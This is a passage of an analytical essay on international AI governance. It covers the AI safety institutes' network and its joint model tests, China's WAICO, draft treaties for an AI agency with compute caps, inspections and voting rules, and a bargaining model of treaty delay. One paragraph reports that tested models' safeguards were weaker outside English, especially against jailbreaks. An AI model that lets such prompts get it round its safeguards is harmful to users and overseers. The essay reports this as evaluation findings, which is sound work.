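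Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU signed the statement in Seoul. Six months later, the network opened in San Francisco with ten members, including Kenya but not Germany or Italy. The members adopted a mission statement covering joint research, testing, guidance and help for countries with less expertise. They and private funders also committed more than 11 million dollars to research on AI-generated content. The United States was the first chair.

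No treaty created the network of AI institutes, so no state had to ratify anything. For the same reason, the network has no powers of its own. It cannot order a company to hand over a model or make a member act on a test result. Most of the institutes lack such powers at home too, and the British and American ones test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with the developers. The EU's AI Office is an exception because it enforces the AI Act, but it holds that power under European law and cannot transfer it to the network.

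The members have run three joint tests:

- **November 2024.** Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, on academic knowledge, on answering in several languages and on whether it invented facts when summarising a text. Small differences in how each institute set up a test changed the scores.
- **February to June 2025.** Singapore and Japan led a test of two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around them. The members also found that they could not rely on an AI model to grade the answers without people checking its work.
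- **July 2025.** Singapore and the United Kingdom led tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Results depended on details such as how many attempts an agent had and how much text it could produce.

Governments learned more from these exercises about testing than about the dangers of any particular model. That was mostly deliberate, and it is useful because an international inspectorate would need agreed methods before anyone accepted its findings. The first two exercises avoided the question of access by using models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone could download, so the institutes did not need the developers' permission. An inspectorate would need access to models that companies have not released in this way.

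### What American policy did to the network

President Trump returned to office two months after the launch. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told other leaders he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United Kingdom renamed its institute the AI Security Institute a few days later. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its new tasks included protecting American companies from what the government considered unnecessary foreign regulation.

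The network dropped "safety" from its name that December and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom coordinates it. The order of events suggests that members wanted a name the United States could accept, although the British change shows that the Americans were not alone in dropping the word.

The practical effect of the new name is harder to judge. The name describes the members' earlier work fairly well, since all three joint tests were about measurement. The United States kept its membership, but the report on the third exercise lists participants from the nine other members and none from the American institute. A project to compare tests of advanced AI is much less useful if the country where companies build most of the leading models does not take part.

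Because the network had no treaty and no member had promised anything, one new government could change its direction within a year. The lack of a treaty also helped the network survive, since the other members could adjust its name and leadership without slowly amending a treaty. If the network had been based on a binding AI safety treaty, the United States would probably have left it or never ratified the treaty.

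### The case that clubs are a first step

Supporters of small founding groups argue that a few willing states can work out rules or methods quickly, and that others will join once these prove useful. The best-known precedent is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which 23 countries signed in 1947. It had 128 members by 1994 and led to the creation of the World Trade Organization in 1995.

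On a smaller scale, text and expertise on AI have moved from smaller groups of states to larger ones. The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, and the next month the G20, which includes China, Russia and India, endorsed principles drawn from them. An AI summit hosted by the United Kingdom in 2023 commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN panel. Both the principles and the report were voluntary, so governments outside the original group could accept them while giving up almost nothing.

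WAICO's supporters say it was designed to work with other bodies. Vladimir Norov, a former head of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, told Xinhua that its strength lay in coordinating other models of governance rather than replacing them, through compatible technical standards and mutual recognition of risk assessments. The agreement commits WAICO to promoting convergence with UN work, and any state may apply to join. António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of a Chinese initiative from 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Hárs points out that Guterres did not explicitly endorse it.

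Judging by the agreements they have signed, several governments do not think they must choose a side. Kenya belongs to the safety institutes' network and has signed the WAICO agreement. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, three of the six non-OECD countries that belonged to the Global Partnership when it merged, have also signed it. Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

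### The case that clubs harden a division

Guey and colleagues read WAICO as the start of a second pole in AI governance. They scored fifteen bodies and documents from 0 to 1 on several themes, then added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracted those for rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the UN panel and dialogue 0, the Global Partnership and the safety institutes' network −1, and the EU's AI Act −2. All the bodies that admitted members by shared values scored below zero. Of the others, only China's own 2023 initiative combined open participation with WAICO's emphasis on development and sovereignty.

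The gap between the poles is real, but the index exaggerates WAICO's isolation. The index adds three themes and subtracts only two, so a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which any state can support, has that score. WAICO's score also had to be based on Chinese statements of intent, while several other texts were finished legal documents. WAICO's signed agreement includes safe and trustworthy AI among its aims.

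A more serious worry is that dissatisfied states may found rival institutions to challenge existing rules, which political scientists call competitive regime creation. China had reason to do this, because it applied to join the world trade system in 1986 and got in only in 2001, after accepting rules that others had written. Founding WAICO lets China help write the rules from the beginning. SESEC describes the organisation as an alternative to accepting existing rules, but also asks whether members will have a real say or simply adopt Chinese standards. The Chinese institute openly describes two "divergent paths", one led by China and the other by the United States.

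Even so, the same institute lists six areas in which it thinks the two sides could still work together, including the risk of AI helping to make biological weapons. An earlier institution founded by China also gives some reason to doubt that such blocs will last. Despite American objections, the United Kingdom, France and Germany became founding members of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China opened in 2016. The bank has since financed projects jointly with the World Bank, its supposed rival. But it had money to lend, and none of the Western governments that joined it have so far joined WAICO.

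The division between China and the United States is also older than WAICO and the safety institutes' network, so the bodies' separate memberships are not evidence that they caused it. Better evidence would be a government leaving one body, or refusing a common standard, because it belonged to another, but there is little sign of this yet. It could happen if WAICO's members adopted technical standards that conflicted with Western ones, because companies would then have to build different products for each market, and Kenya or Brazil might have to choose between the two groups.

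The evidence that small groups grow into broader ones also has a weakness. The Global Partnership on AI grew largely by merging with the OECD, and neither it nor the safety institutes' network has admitted China. Only advice has spread from smaller groups to larger ones, and governments can take advice from a rival without letting it inspect anything. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade gave outsiders a stronger reason to join, because its members had cut tariffs for one another and countries that stayed out had no right to the same terms. A government that stays out of WAICO or the safety institutes' network misses some training and a share in some tests.

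## Proposals for an AI agency with binding powers

Governments could found the existing AI bodies quickly because they gave up almost nothing by joining. Researchers have drafted agreements that would require much more of them. Foreign inspectors could enter data centres and, under the strictest drafts, companies would have to stop training more powerful models. Governments are not negotiating any of these drafts, but each contains choices about powers and seats that negotiators would have to make.

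### Three drafts compared

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction if companies built it with anything like current methods. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, would create an International Superintelligence Agency to prevent this. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reused much of this draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* but put the United States and China in charge. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

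*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would promote advanced AI while checking that developers build it safely. It also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would control who can buy the most advanced chips.

| | Book treaty | Scher and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | No training run above 10²⁴ operations | The same | No ban; regulators assess the largest runs |
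| Executive organ | Council of 15: the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states | Council of the United States and China, which can add members | Not specified |
| Voting | One vote each; a majority orders an inspection | Both must agree, and each can veto the staff's decisions | Not specified |
| Inspectors | Agency staff; for a surprise inspection, both the accuser and the inspected state approve the team | Mainly American and Chinese inspectors, with a technical body coordinating | Agency auditors, in a late phase |
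| Violators | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or attack by individual states | Diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then other means of disrupting the project | No access to the most advanced chips |

The limit of 10²⁴ applies to the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times as many. Under either of the two strict drafts, companies could keep running existing models but could not train new ones above the limit, and they would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. To make these rules enforceable, governments would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into a declared facility.

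Limiting computing power would not be enough, because better AI methods have cut the operations needed for a given ability by about two thirds a year. The two strict drafts therefore also restrict research into such methods. That restriction would be hard to defend in the United States, where the constitution protects speech. The book treaty's notes cite a 1979 case in which the American government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but gave up before the Supreme Court could rule.

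An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), set the same limit of 10²⁴ but left the agency, and the dispute over who would control it, to later "good-faith negotiations". Until then, states would report suspected breaches to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Governments could sign such a treaty without first agreeing on seats, but they would be accepting the limit before they knew who would enforce it.

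### What would happen to violators

Under the book's treaty, the council could call for sanctions or require a state to give up its AI hardware. But any member with "credible evidence" of a dangerous project could also take "protective actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. The council would review a strike only afterwards. Members would promise not to retaliate if the action was necessary and proportionate.

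The clause also covers countries that never joined, although a treaty cannot oblige a non-member to accept an attack. The drafters base it on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which they extend to pre-emptive strikes, a reading many governments reject. Few countries have the forces to carry out such a strike far from home, so the clause would shift power from the council's fifteen members, who have equal votes, to those few countries.

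Belfield's penalty is milder and would need the cooperation of only a few countries. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in making advanced chips, and a country cannot rely on a stockpile for long because new generations soon make it obsolete. However, the penalty is vulnerable to smuggling. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. China could also learn to make comparable chips, though Belfield expected that to take years or decades.

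### Special rights for the United States and China

Scher and colleagues give the two countries control because no agreement would work without them, and because a small council can change the rules quickly. Inspectors from both countries would also have to approve, in person, every monitored training run in any member country. An Indian university planning a run above 10²² operations would need written permission from both an American and a Chinese official. The technical body would share information about the run with both governments, whereas the agency in the book treaty would keep such information to itself unless it found a violation.

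Other states would probably resent this inequality, even though the United States and China would accept the same limits as everyone else and would give up more because they have the leading AI companies. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, the nuclear powers kept the weapons they asked others to forgo. Scher and colleagues expect other powerful states to bargain for seats on the council. Each addition would need the consent of both founders.

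The book treaty would allocate seats according to the politics of 1945. Russia, France and the United Kingdom would have permanent seats, while Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which are essential to making chips, would have to win elections. The five permanent members would have no veto, so any eight states could order an inspection in the United States or China, which neither country has shown any sign of accepting.

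Bad voting rules would also be hard to correct. Every member would have to accept an amendment, or at least not reject one that the council recommended. The IAEA requires only two thirds of its members to accept an amendment, yet its latest change to board seats, from 1999, still lacks enough acceptances to take effect.

Belfield thought the most likely agency would consist of the United States and its allies, without China, because of the general hostility between the two countries, Chinese objections to American chip controls, and American fears of espionage. Such a group could agree sooner, but it could not inspect China, the country that most worries the United States. China could in theory regain access to chips by accepting inspection, which Belfield considered better than controls that offer no such option.

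### Fifteen seats and ten votes

The voting rule matters a great deal. Suppose a council has fifteen members, including the United States and China, and needs ten votes to order an inspection. Every member votes, including the one under suspicion.

With equal votes, any six members can block an inspection, so the United States and China together would need four allies to block one. Ten countries with no advanced AI could send inspectors into an American data centre even if both objected.

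Votes could instead be weighted by computing power. Gomes cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that give the United States about three quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. Suppose the United States therefore had 75 votes out of 100, China had 15, and the other thirteen members shared the last 10. The threshold for an inspection, ten votes out of fifteen, is two thirds, so it would become 67 votes out of 100. The United States could then order an inspection alone, and all the other members together could not stop it.

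In the final case, members have equal votes again, but the United States and China each have a veto. Either can protect itself, its allies or its companies from inspection, while the other thirteen members can still be inspected.

| Voting rule | Who can order an inspection | Who can block one |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | Any ten members | Any six members |
| Votes weighted 75, 15 and 10 | The United States alone | The United States alone |
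| Equal votes and two vetoes | Any ten members, if neither the United States nor China objects | The United States alone, China alone, or any six members |

Negotiators could compromise by capping the weights. For example, the United States might have 40 votes, China 30, and the other thirteen members an equal share of the remaining 30. If an inspection needs 67 votes, the United States can block it alone, but China needs two smaller members to join it. If the requirement is 75, China can also block alone, without the treaty formally granting a veto. The smaller states gain too, because eleven of them together can then stop an inspection that the United States and China both want.

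The International Monetary Fund shows a similar effect. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) compares each member's share of the votes with its voting power, a measure of how often its vote could change the result. Mexico has 1.8 per cent of the votes, but its share of the voting power is about 1.7 per cent when decisions need half the votes and 2.3 per cent when they need 85 per cent of the votes.

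If an AI agency barred an accused state from voting, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, it could undo much of this bargaining. The United States and China would lose their vetoes in cases against them, which are the cases they wanted vetoes for.

Scher and colleagues' proposal gives each of the two powers a veto and leaves out the other thirteen votes. Inspections could still be useful, since each power would have its own inspectors at the other's declared facilities and could keep using satellites and spies. If one power vetoed a surprise inspection, the other would probably treat the refusal as a warning.

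### Taiwan's factories

An agency that tracks chips has to start in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips. China claims the island as its territory, and Taiwan is not a member of the UN. Under the treaty proposed in the book, any factory the agency could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, so the parties could not postpone an arrangement for Taiwan.

Taiwan could admit inspectors and declare itself bound by the AI agreement without signing it. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA, which inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

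This solves the problem of Taiwan's legal status, but not of who would be in charge. China is one of many members at the IAEA, but on a two-member council it would have a veto over the rules for Taiwan's most important industry, while Taiwan would have no vote. Belfield's plan counts Taiwan among the allied chip producers that could withhold chips from China. That would suit Taiwan much better but give China a strong reason to oppose the agency.

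### What inspectors would need to see

Under the book treaty, a government would have to give the agency a register of its larger groups of chips, with their locations and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. To find out what the chips were doing, inspectors could watch them through cameras, measure their power use and network traffic, or rerun part of the declared work elsewhere to see whether the results matched. Before a monitored training run, inspectors would also see the code and, under supervision, the data. To enforce the limits on research, they could interview scientists and track where they worked.

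States have several reasons to fear registering their data centres and admitting inspectors. A register of data centres is also a list of targets, and Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that chips in fewer places would be easier to "surveil and disable". A data centre may do military as well as commercial work. Training code contains methods that companies spend heavily to develop. The drafts would require supervised access and a log of who saw what, and Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors to remove storage devices. These rules would make files harder to copy, but an inspector who understood a method could still pass it on.

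Belfield's proposal would give inspectors less access. Most monitoring would be remote, and inspectors visiting the largest data centres would check a random selection of chips only for tampering with the monitoring equipment. Companies would find this easier to accept, but it depends on chips with built-in monitoring features that cheaters could not disable.

Researchers disagree about how much inspectors could achieve today. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), governments could begin on-site inspections now, though these need many staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The paper says the highest level of assurance, meant to catch a state that is actively deceiving inspectors, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more confident that governments can constrain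 advanced AI in ways outsiders can verify and audit.

Hidden facilities are the hardest part. A group of 16 H100s, the largest that the strict drafts leave unmonitored, would need about two years at full speed to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis to show that a facility equivalent to 10,000 H100s is detectable, and it is unclear how much smaller a facility would have to be to escape notice. A facility equivalent to 1,000 H100s could reach the limit in about twelve days. Tracking chips from the factory and protecting whistleblowers would narrow this gap in detection, but the drafters cannot show that these measures would close it.

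*How to Catch a GPU* also leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and acknowledges that law, commerce and sovereignty may limit verification before technology does. Verification matters to negotiators from the start because governments seldom give up an advantage in return for a promise they cannot check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on verification.

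### No seats for companies

Companies own most of the chips and know the most about the models, but neither of the two drafts that specify a council gives them a seat on it. In Belfield's proposal, six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft, could supply enough reports to start a registry of advanced chips. Belfield also proposes a separate partnership between governments and companies to build the most advanced models.

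An AI agency could in principle give companies votes, just as employers and workers vote alongside governments at the International Labour Organization. But the companies would then be voting on inspections of themselves and their competitors. Many of the obvious candidates are American, so other governments would see company seats as extra votes for the United States.

Companies would probably prefer Belfield's plan to the strict drafts. Under his plan they could keep building larger models and would deal with one set of rules instead of a dozen. That could win their support, as protected export markets won the chemical industry's support for the chemical weapons ban. The strict drafts would stop their main line of development, possibly for decades.

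In May 2026, OpenAI backed an international AI body led by the United States, with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

### What other countries would get in return

Most countries cannot train advanced models. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the kind of chips that AI needs. Governments that cannot train such models would give up little for now under a limit on huge training runs, but they would have to accept inspectors and could not hope to build such models themselves while the limit lasted.

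In exchange, the book treaty offers members easier access to AI chips, which non-members could buy only in exceptional cases. It also provides for help with skills and safe uses of AI, but voluntary contributions would fund this help. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to computing power, with sanctions for countries that still refuse. Belfield's agency would have a formal duty to share the benefits of AI, modelled on the IAEA's promotion of nuclear energy, and its members could import the newest chips.

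Belfield's offer is the best of the three because members would gain access to technology that was still improving. The strict drafts would give them access to technology that had stopped advancing, and poorer countries can already download many existing models for free. Belfield concedes that importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent conditions on their chips. Gomes makes a related argument that restrictions on downloadable models may drive people towards unsupervised suppliers unless governments offer a supervised alternative.

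### The sceptics' case and the drafters' replies

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argues that governments will not create an AI agency with binding powers before a crisis. The United States wants little on AI from other countries that it could not achieve alone. Verification would expose the secrets of the two powers most anxious to protect them. Governments also disagree about how important AI is, and their views will keep changing while diplomats negotiate. Leicht cites the EU's AI Act, which began as technical consumer legislation and nearly collapsed when political leaders noticed AI and reopened settled compromises.

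Scher and colleagues concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to stop AI development. They expect this to change if leaders come to believe the chance of extinction is even 10 per cent. Belfield expected safety tests of new models to produce evidence that would bring governments to a shared view of the danger. Evidence has accumulated since then, including from the UN panel, but the White House remains unconvinced.

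*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the lack of consensus on AI's risks among the common objections to an "IAEA for AI", and contrasts it with the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima. But the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed in 1946 despite that shared alarm, which suggests that consensus on AI's risks would not be enough to create such an agency.

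Belfield defends verification on the grounds that training AI needs enormous, visible infrastructure, in reply to critics who often object that AI is software and can't be counted like uranium. By 2030 a single training run might use five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. Many steps in making AI chips also depend on just one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has at least six manufacturers. These arguments are strong for the largest projects, but they would weaken if developers learned to build dangerous models with much less computing power, as both Belfield and Scher and colleagues admit.

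Enforcement against a great power is even harder. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) notes that the IAEA could report Iran's violations but not punish them, and that Russia protected Syria in the Security Council after inspectors found that Syria had broken the chemical weapons ban. The drafters try to avoid such a veto in the Council by letting states impose sanctions or act on their own. This might work against a small country, but against the United States or China it would depend on how much risk the other was willing to take.

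Rivalry makes the United States and China each reluctant to move first. Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President JD Vance raised the possibility that America would pause and China would not: "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes the remark as a reason to develop better verification. Scher and colleagues agree that a pause by one country would achieve little, and they argue for binding both countries at once because they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up with the United States in about six months.

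Some sceptics doubt that China's regulators are independent enough to enforce a treaty against the state's wishes. *Local detours on a narrow path* treats this as a real but not fatal weakness, because the IAEA already inspects civil nuclear sites in China alongside Chinese agencies that answer to the Communist Party. However, those inspections do not cover China's weapons, while the draft AI treaties would also limit military projects.

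Leicht, like Scher and colleagues, wants texts ready for when leaders suddenly decide to act. Leicht favors short, separate measures that leaders could adopt quickly at a crisis meeting, while Scher and colleagues offer a complete system. Which approach is better depends largely on the danger. Governments would still have time to write a narrow treaty after a cyberattack or a disease outbreak, but not if the first disaster were a superintelligence that nobody could control.

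### Timetables and official positions in late 2026

None of the drafts sets a date for governments to finish negotiating. The book treaty and its successor do set a 120-day deadline for the first task after entry into force, which is to find, list and gather all the larger groups of chips. The book treaty has no rule on which ratifications it needs to enter into force, the issue that has kept the nuclear test ban treaty from taking effect since 1996.

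Belfield expected the process to take years or decades. National AI safety institutes would first test new models and agree on methods, and summits would turn those methods into common standards. Monitoring would come next, followed by trial inspections of data centres. The institutes have run joint tests, but governments have not completed even the early steps. Scher and colleagues would also begin with transparency and confidence-building before the full agreement. The book treaty's drafters advise against smaller steps because they think the situation is already out of control.

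In September 2026 the United States officially saw no need for global controls on AI, while China, the other leading power, was not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China can hold this position more easily while the United States refuses, because nobody is asking China to open its data centres. The twenty governments that raised the idea of a verification institution that month did not propose who would run it.

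The United States and China have nevertheless discussed the risks directly. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in September that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. Shortly before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that officials had discussed a proposal for the two countries to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). Miotti's draft includes a hotline for the same purpose. The two governments could set up a hotline without inspectors, a council or an agreement on the council's membership.

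## Why stronger powers take longer to agree

Governments took about a year to agree on a UN panel that writes reports about AI, and twelve and a half years to agree on a treaty that lets inspectors into chemical plants. The table ranks the main bodies and failed attempts roughly by the powers they hold or would have held. Years are counted from the first formal proposal, or from the start of negotiations where the idea was much older.

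| Body or attempt | Years from proposal to text | Years from text to operation | Strongest power | How states decided on the text | States at the founding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety institutes' network, 2024 | Under 1 | 0.5 | Convene, with joint tests | Each signed a statement | 10 members, including the EU |
| Global Partnership on AI, 2020 | About 2 in all | Included | Assess evidence | Invited states chose to join | 14 and the EU |
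| UN AI panel, 2025 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Assess evidence | Majority vote possible, but nobody asked for one | 193 |
| China-led AI organisation (WAICO), 2026 | 1.0 | Not yet, after 0.4 | Recommend | Invited states chose to sign | 29 |
| Council of Europe's AI treaty, 2024 | 4.7 | Not yet, after 2.5 | Recommend | Adoption by the Council's ministers | 46 members, 11 observers |
| Atomic energy agency (IAEA), 1957 | 2.9 | 0.8 | Inspect, mainly what it supplied | Vote at a conference | 81 |
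| Test-ban organisation, 1996 | 2.7 | 0.2 for sensors; no inspectors after 30 | Inspect, once the treaty is in force | Consensus, then an Assembly vote | 158 in favour |
| Chemical weapons inspectorate, 1997 | 12.5 | 4.7 | Inspect | Consensus | About 40 negotiated |
| Biological weapons protocol, 1995 to 2001 | No text after 6.5 | None | Inspect | Consensus | Open to all members of the 1975 convention |
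| Atomic authority proposed in 1946 | No text after 3.4 | None | Own plants and punish | Security Council, with vetoes | 12 negotiated |
| Autonomous weapons talks, from 2013 | No text after 13 | None | No body planned | Consensus | 128 |

The pattern is clear for bodies with the weakest and strongest powers. Governments took no more than about two years to set up the bodies that only study issues or convene meetings. Of the five attempts at an inspectorate, two collapsed, one took seventeen years, and one has a treaty that is still not in force.

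The pattern is weaker for bodies with mid-level powers. The IAEA had the formal power to send inspectors and opened within four years of Eisenhower's speech, while the Council of Europe took longer than that to write a treaty whose supervisors can only make recommendations. One reason is that the IAEA's inspectors could at first enter very few places, so governments had given up less than the formal power suggests.

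The complete test ban took almost four decades, counting from the early talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, although the negotiations that produced the treaty lasted under three years. By July 1963 the two countries had already bargained for six years, and the number of inspections was one of the main obstacles. The talks on autonomous weapons are an exception, since governments spent thirteen years on them without planning any inspectorate. The powers of an international body cannot explain that delay, because the governments were protecting their freedom to build the weapons.

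Eleven cases are too few to show why some attempts took longer than others. The slowest dealt with weapons, were negotiated under a consensus rule or a veto, and involved rival military powers, regardless of what inspectors they proposed. Theory can at least suggest which of these differences should matter.

### The value of better terms

In the 1980s many political scientists compared international cooperation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating once but loses the other's cooperation afterwards. They concluded that states which care more about the future should find it easier to cooperate, because they have more to lose by cheating. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that states must first choose an agreement. There are nearly always several that both sides would prefer to none, and they disagree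 about which is best. A lasting agreement gives a lasting advantage to the side whose version is adopted, so each side has more reason to hold out for its own.

Fearon modelled this as a war of attrition, a contest in which two sides wait for each other to give in. In a simple version, two states can share a benefit worth 1 a year, but both get nothing until they agree on terms. The state that concedes then receives 1 − *p* every year and the other receives *p*, which is more than half. Each state discounts the future at a rate *r*. If *r* is 0.05, a state values a benefit next year about 5 per cent less than the same benefit today, and receiving 1 a year for ever is worth 1/*r*, or 20, now.

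Consider a state deciding whether to hold out a little longer:

- Waiting costs it 1 − *p* a year, the share it could already be receiving if it conceded.
- If the other side gives in first, the state will receive *p* instead of 1 − *p* for ever. The difference is 2*p* − 1 a year, which is worth (2*p* − 1)/*r* today.

Suppose the other side concedes at a steady rate of *h* per year. If *h* were high, the state would never concede, because victory would be close. If *h* were low, it would concede at once. A standoff of uncertain length can therefore continue only when the expected gain from waiting exactly equals the cost:

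*h* × (2*p* − 1)/*r* = 1 − *p*

Rearranging this gives *h* = *r*(1 − *p*)/(2*p* − 1). The same calculation applies to the other state, and a concession by either one ends the contest, so agreement arrives at a rate of 2*h*. The average wait is 1 divided by that rate:

Expected delay = (2*p* − 1)/(2*r*(1 − *p*))

If the winner gets 60 per cent of the benefit and the discount rate is 5 per cent, each state concedes at a rate of 0.1 a year, and the expected delay is 5 years. If the discount rate is 20 per cent, the expected delay is only 1.25 years. Actual delays vary widely around these averages, so in the first case there is about a 14 per cent chance that the states still have no agreement after ten years.

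The delay also depends heavily on how unequal the terms are. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the expected wait is about two years for a 55–45 split and twenty years for a 75–25 split. Doubling the whole benefit does not change the wait, because it doubles both what a state gains by winning and what it loses by waiting. In this model, then, stronger powers delay agreement if they make the terms more unequal, not simply because they make the body more valuable. An inspectorate could have this effect if controlling it would let one state protect its own laboratories and expose a rival's.

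A standoff wastes the same share of the total value at both discount rates. In the five-year example, each state can expect no more than it would have got by conceding on the first day, which is 8 out of a total of 20. Together they can expect 16, so they waste 4, or a fifth of the total. With the higher discount rate the delay is much shorter, but they still waste a fifth because impatient states mind each lost year more. These figures use the governments' own valuation, and people who would be safer under the agreement may consider five years without it a much greater loss.

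### The cost of waiting and the risk of cheating

So far, having no agreement has cost the states only the benefits they could have shared. It may also do active harm, through an arms race or accidents that common rules would have prevented. If this costs each state *c* a year, conceding a year earlier saves it 1 − *p* + *c*, and the formula becomes:

Expected delay = (2*p* − 1)/(2*r*(1 − *p* + *c*))

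With a 60–40 split and a 5 per cent discount rate, a cost of 0.4 a year cuts the expected delay from 5 years to 2.5. Fearon gives an example with much higher costs, in which the worse deal is worth five units a year more than no deal and the better deal six more. With a 10 per cent discount rate, the two states agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time.

His model also includes what happens after the agreement. A state that cheats gains until the other side notices, and after that neither cooperates again. A state will keep to the agreement if the future cooperation it would lose is worth more than what it could gain before being caught. The table adds this to the 60–40 example, assuming that a state gains 2 a year while its cheating goes unnoticed, twice the whole yearly benefit. The last column gives the longest that cheating can go unnoticed without making the state with the worse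 terms prefer to cheat.

| Discount rate | Yearly cost of having no agreement | Expected delay | Longest detection time at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 years | 4.5 years |
| 5% | 0.4 | 2.5 years | 8.1 years |
| 20% | 0 | 1.25 years | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.6 years | 2.0 years |

Patient states can keep an agreement even if they are slow to catch cheats, but they also take four times as long to reach it. Fearon's main point is that a long future helps states keep an agreement but also gives them a reason to delay it. When having no agreement does more harm, states reach one sooner and keep it more easily.

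If cheating would take too long to detect, neither version of the agreement would hold, so the states have nothing worth bargaining over. Fearon expects governments in this position to discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign vague texts for political reasons, or not negotiate at all. Governments have mostly responded to advanced AI in these ways, calling for verification without negotiating it and signing declarations that commit them to very little.

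The model may be too optimistic about cheating on AI agreements. It assumes that a state can punish a cheater by withdrawing its own cooperation. Fearon notes that this threat weakens when states' current actions change their relative power later. If a government secretly trained a far more capable system than anyone else had, it might no longer care whether the others cooperated. States that feared this would want faster detection than the table suggests, and therefore more intrusive inspectors.

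### What the model leaves out

The most restrictive assumption is that the states can choose only between two deals, when in reality they could often settle on something in between. If bargainers know each other's interests and can make any offer they like, standard theory predicts that they will agree at once, however patient they are. Fearon defends the assumption by arguing that governments rarely negotiate this way. A new offer may require a fresh compromise between ministries and interest groups at home, so governments tend to keep their position and wait. Some prizes are also hard to divide, such as a veto, which a state either has or lacks, although negotiators can approximate a compromise by weighting votes.

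The two states in the example also know exactly what an agreement is worth to each other. Fearon considered the case where each state knows only its own losses from going without a deal. States with small losses then hold out longest and tend to win, and delay becomes a way for a state to prove that its losses are small. Expected delay still grows as states put more weight on the future.

Even with full information, Fearon's model allows one side to give in immediately because both expect it to. The five-year delay occurs when neither side has a reason to give in first. Other models, in which states can make many offers, sometimes predict that patience shortens bargaining. Fearon's result is therefore a reason to expect long standoffs in some cases, but its numbers should not be read as forecasts.

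The reason an agreement might be short-lived also matters. States have less reason to hold out if the opportunity to cooperate may disappear soon, for example because the technology moves on. A treaty that expires ten years after signing doesn't weaken their reason to hold out in the same way, because a year's delay only moves those ten years. Winning the bargaining is worth less than under a permanent treaty, but so is starting early, and in the simple example the expected delay stays the same.

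When more than two states negotiate, a state that holds out faces another pressure to settle, because the others may go ahead without it. When Britain slowed the negotiations on the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty on a common European market, France and Germany threatened to form their own trade area. Such a threat works only against a state the others can do without. An agreement to limit advanced AI would achieve little without the United States or China, so neither has much reason to fear exclusion.

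### Holding out, or wanting no agreement

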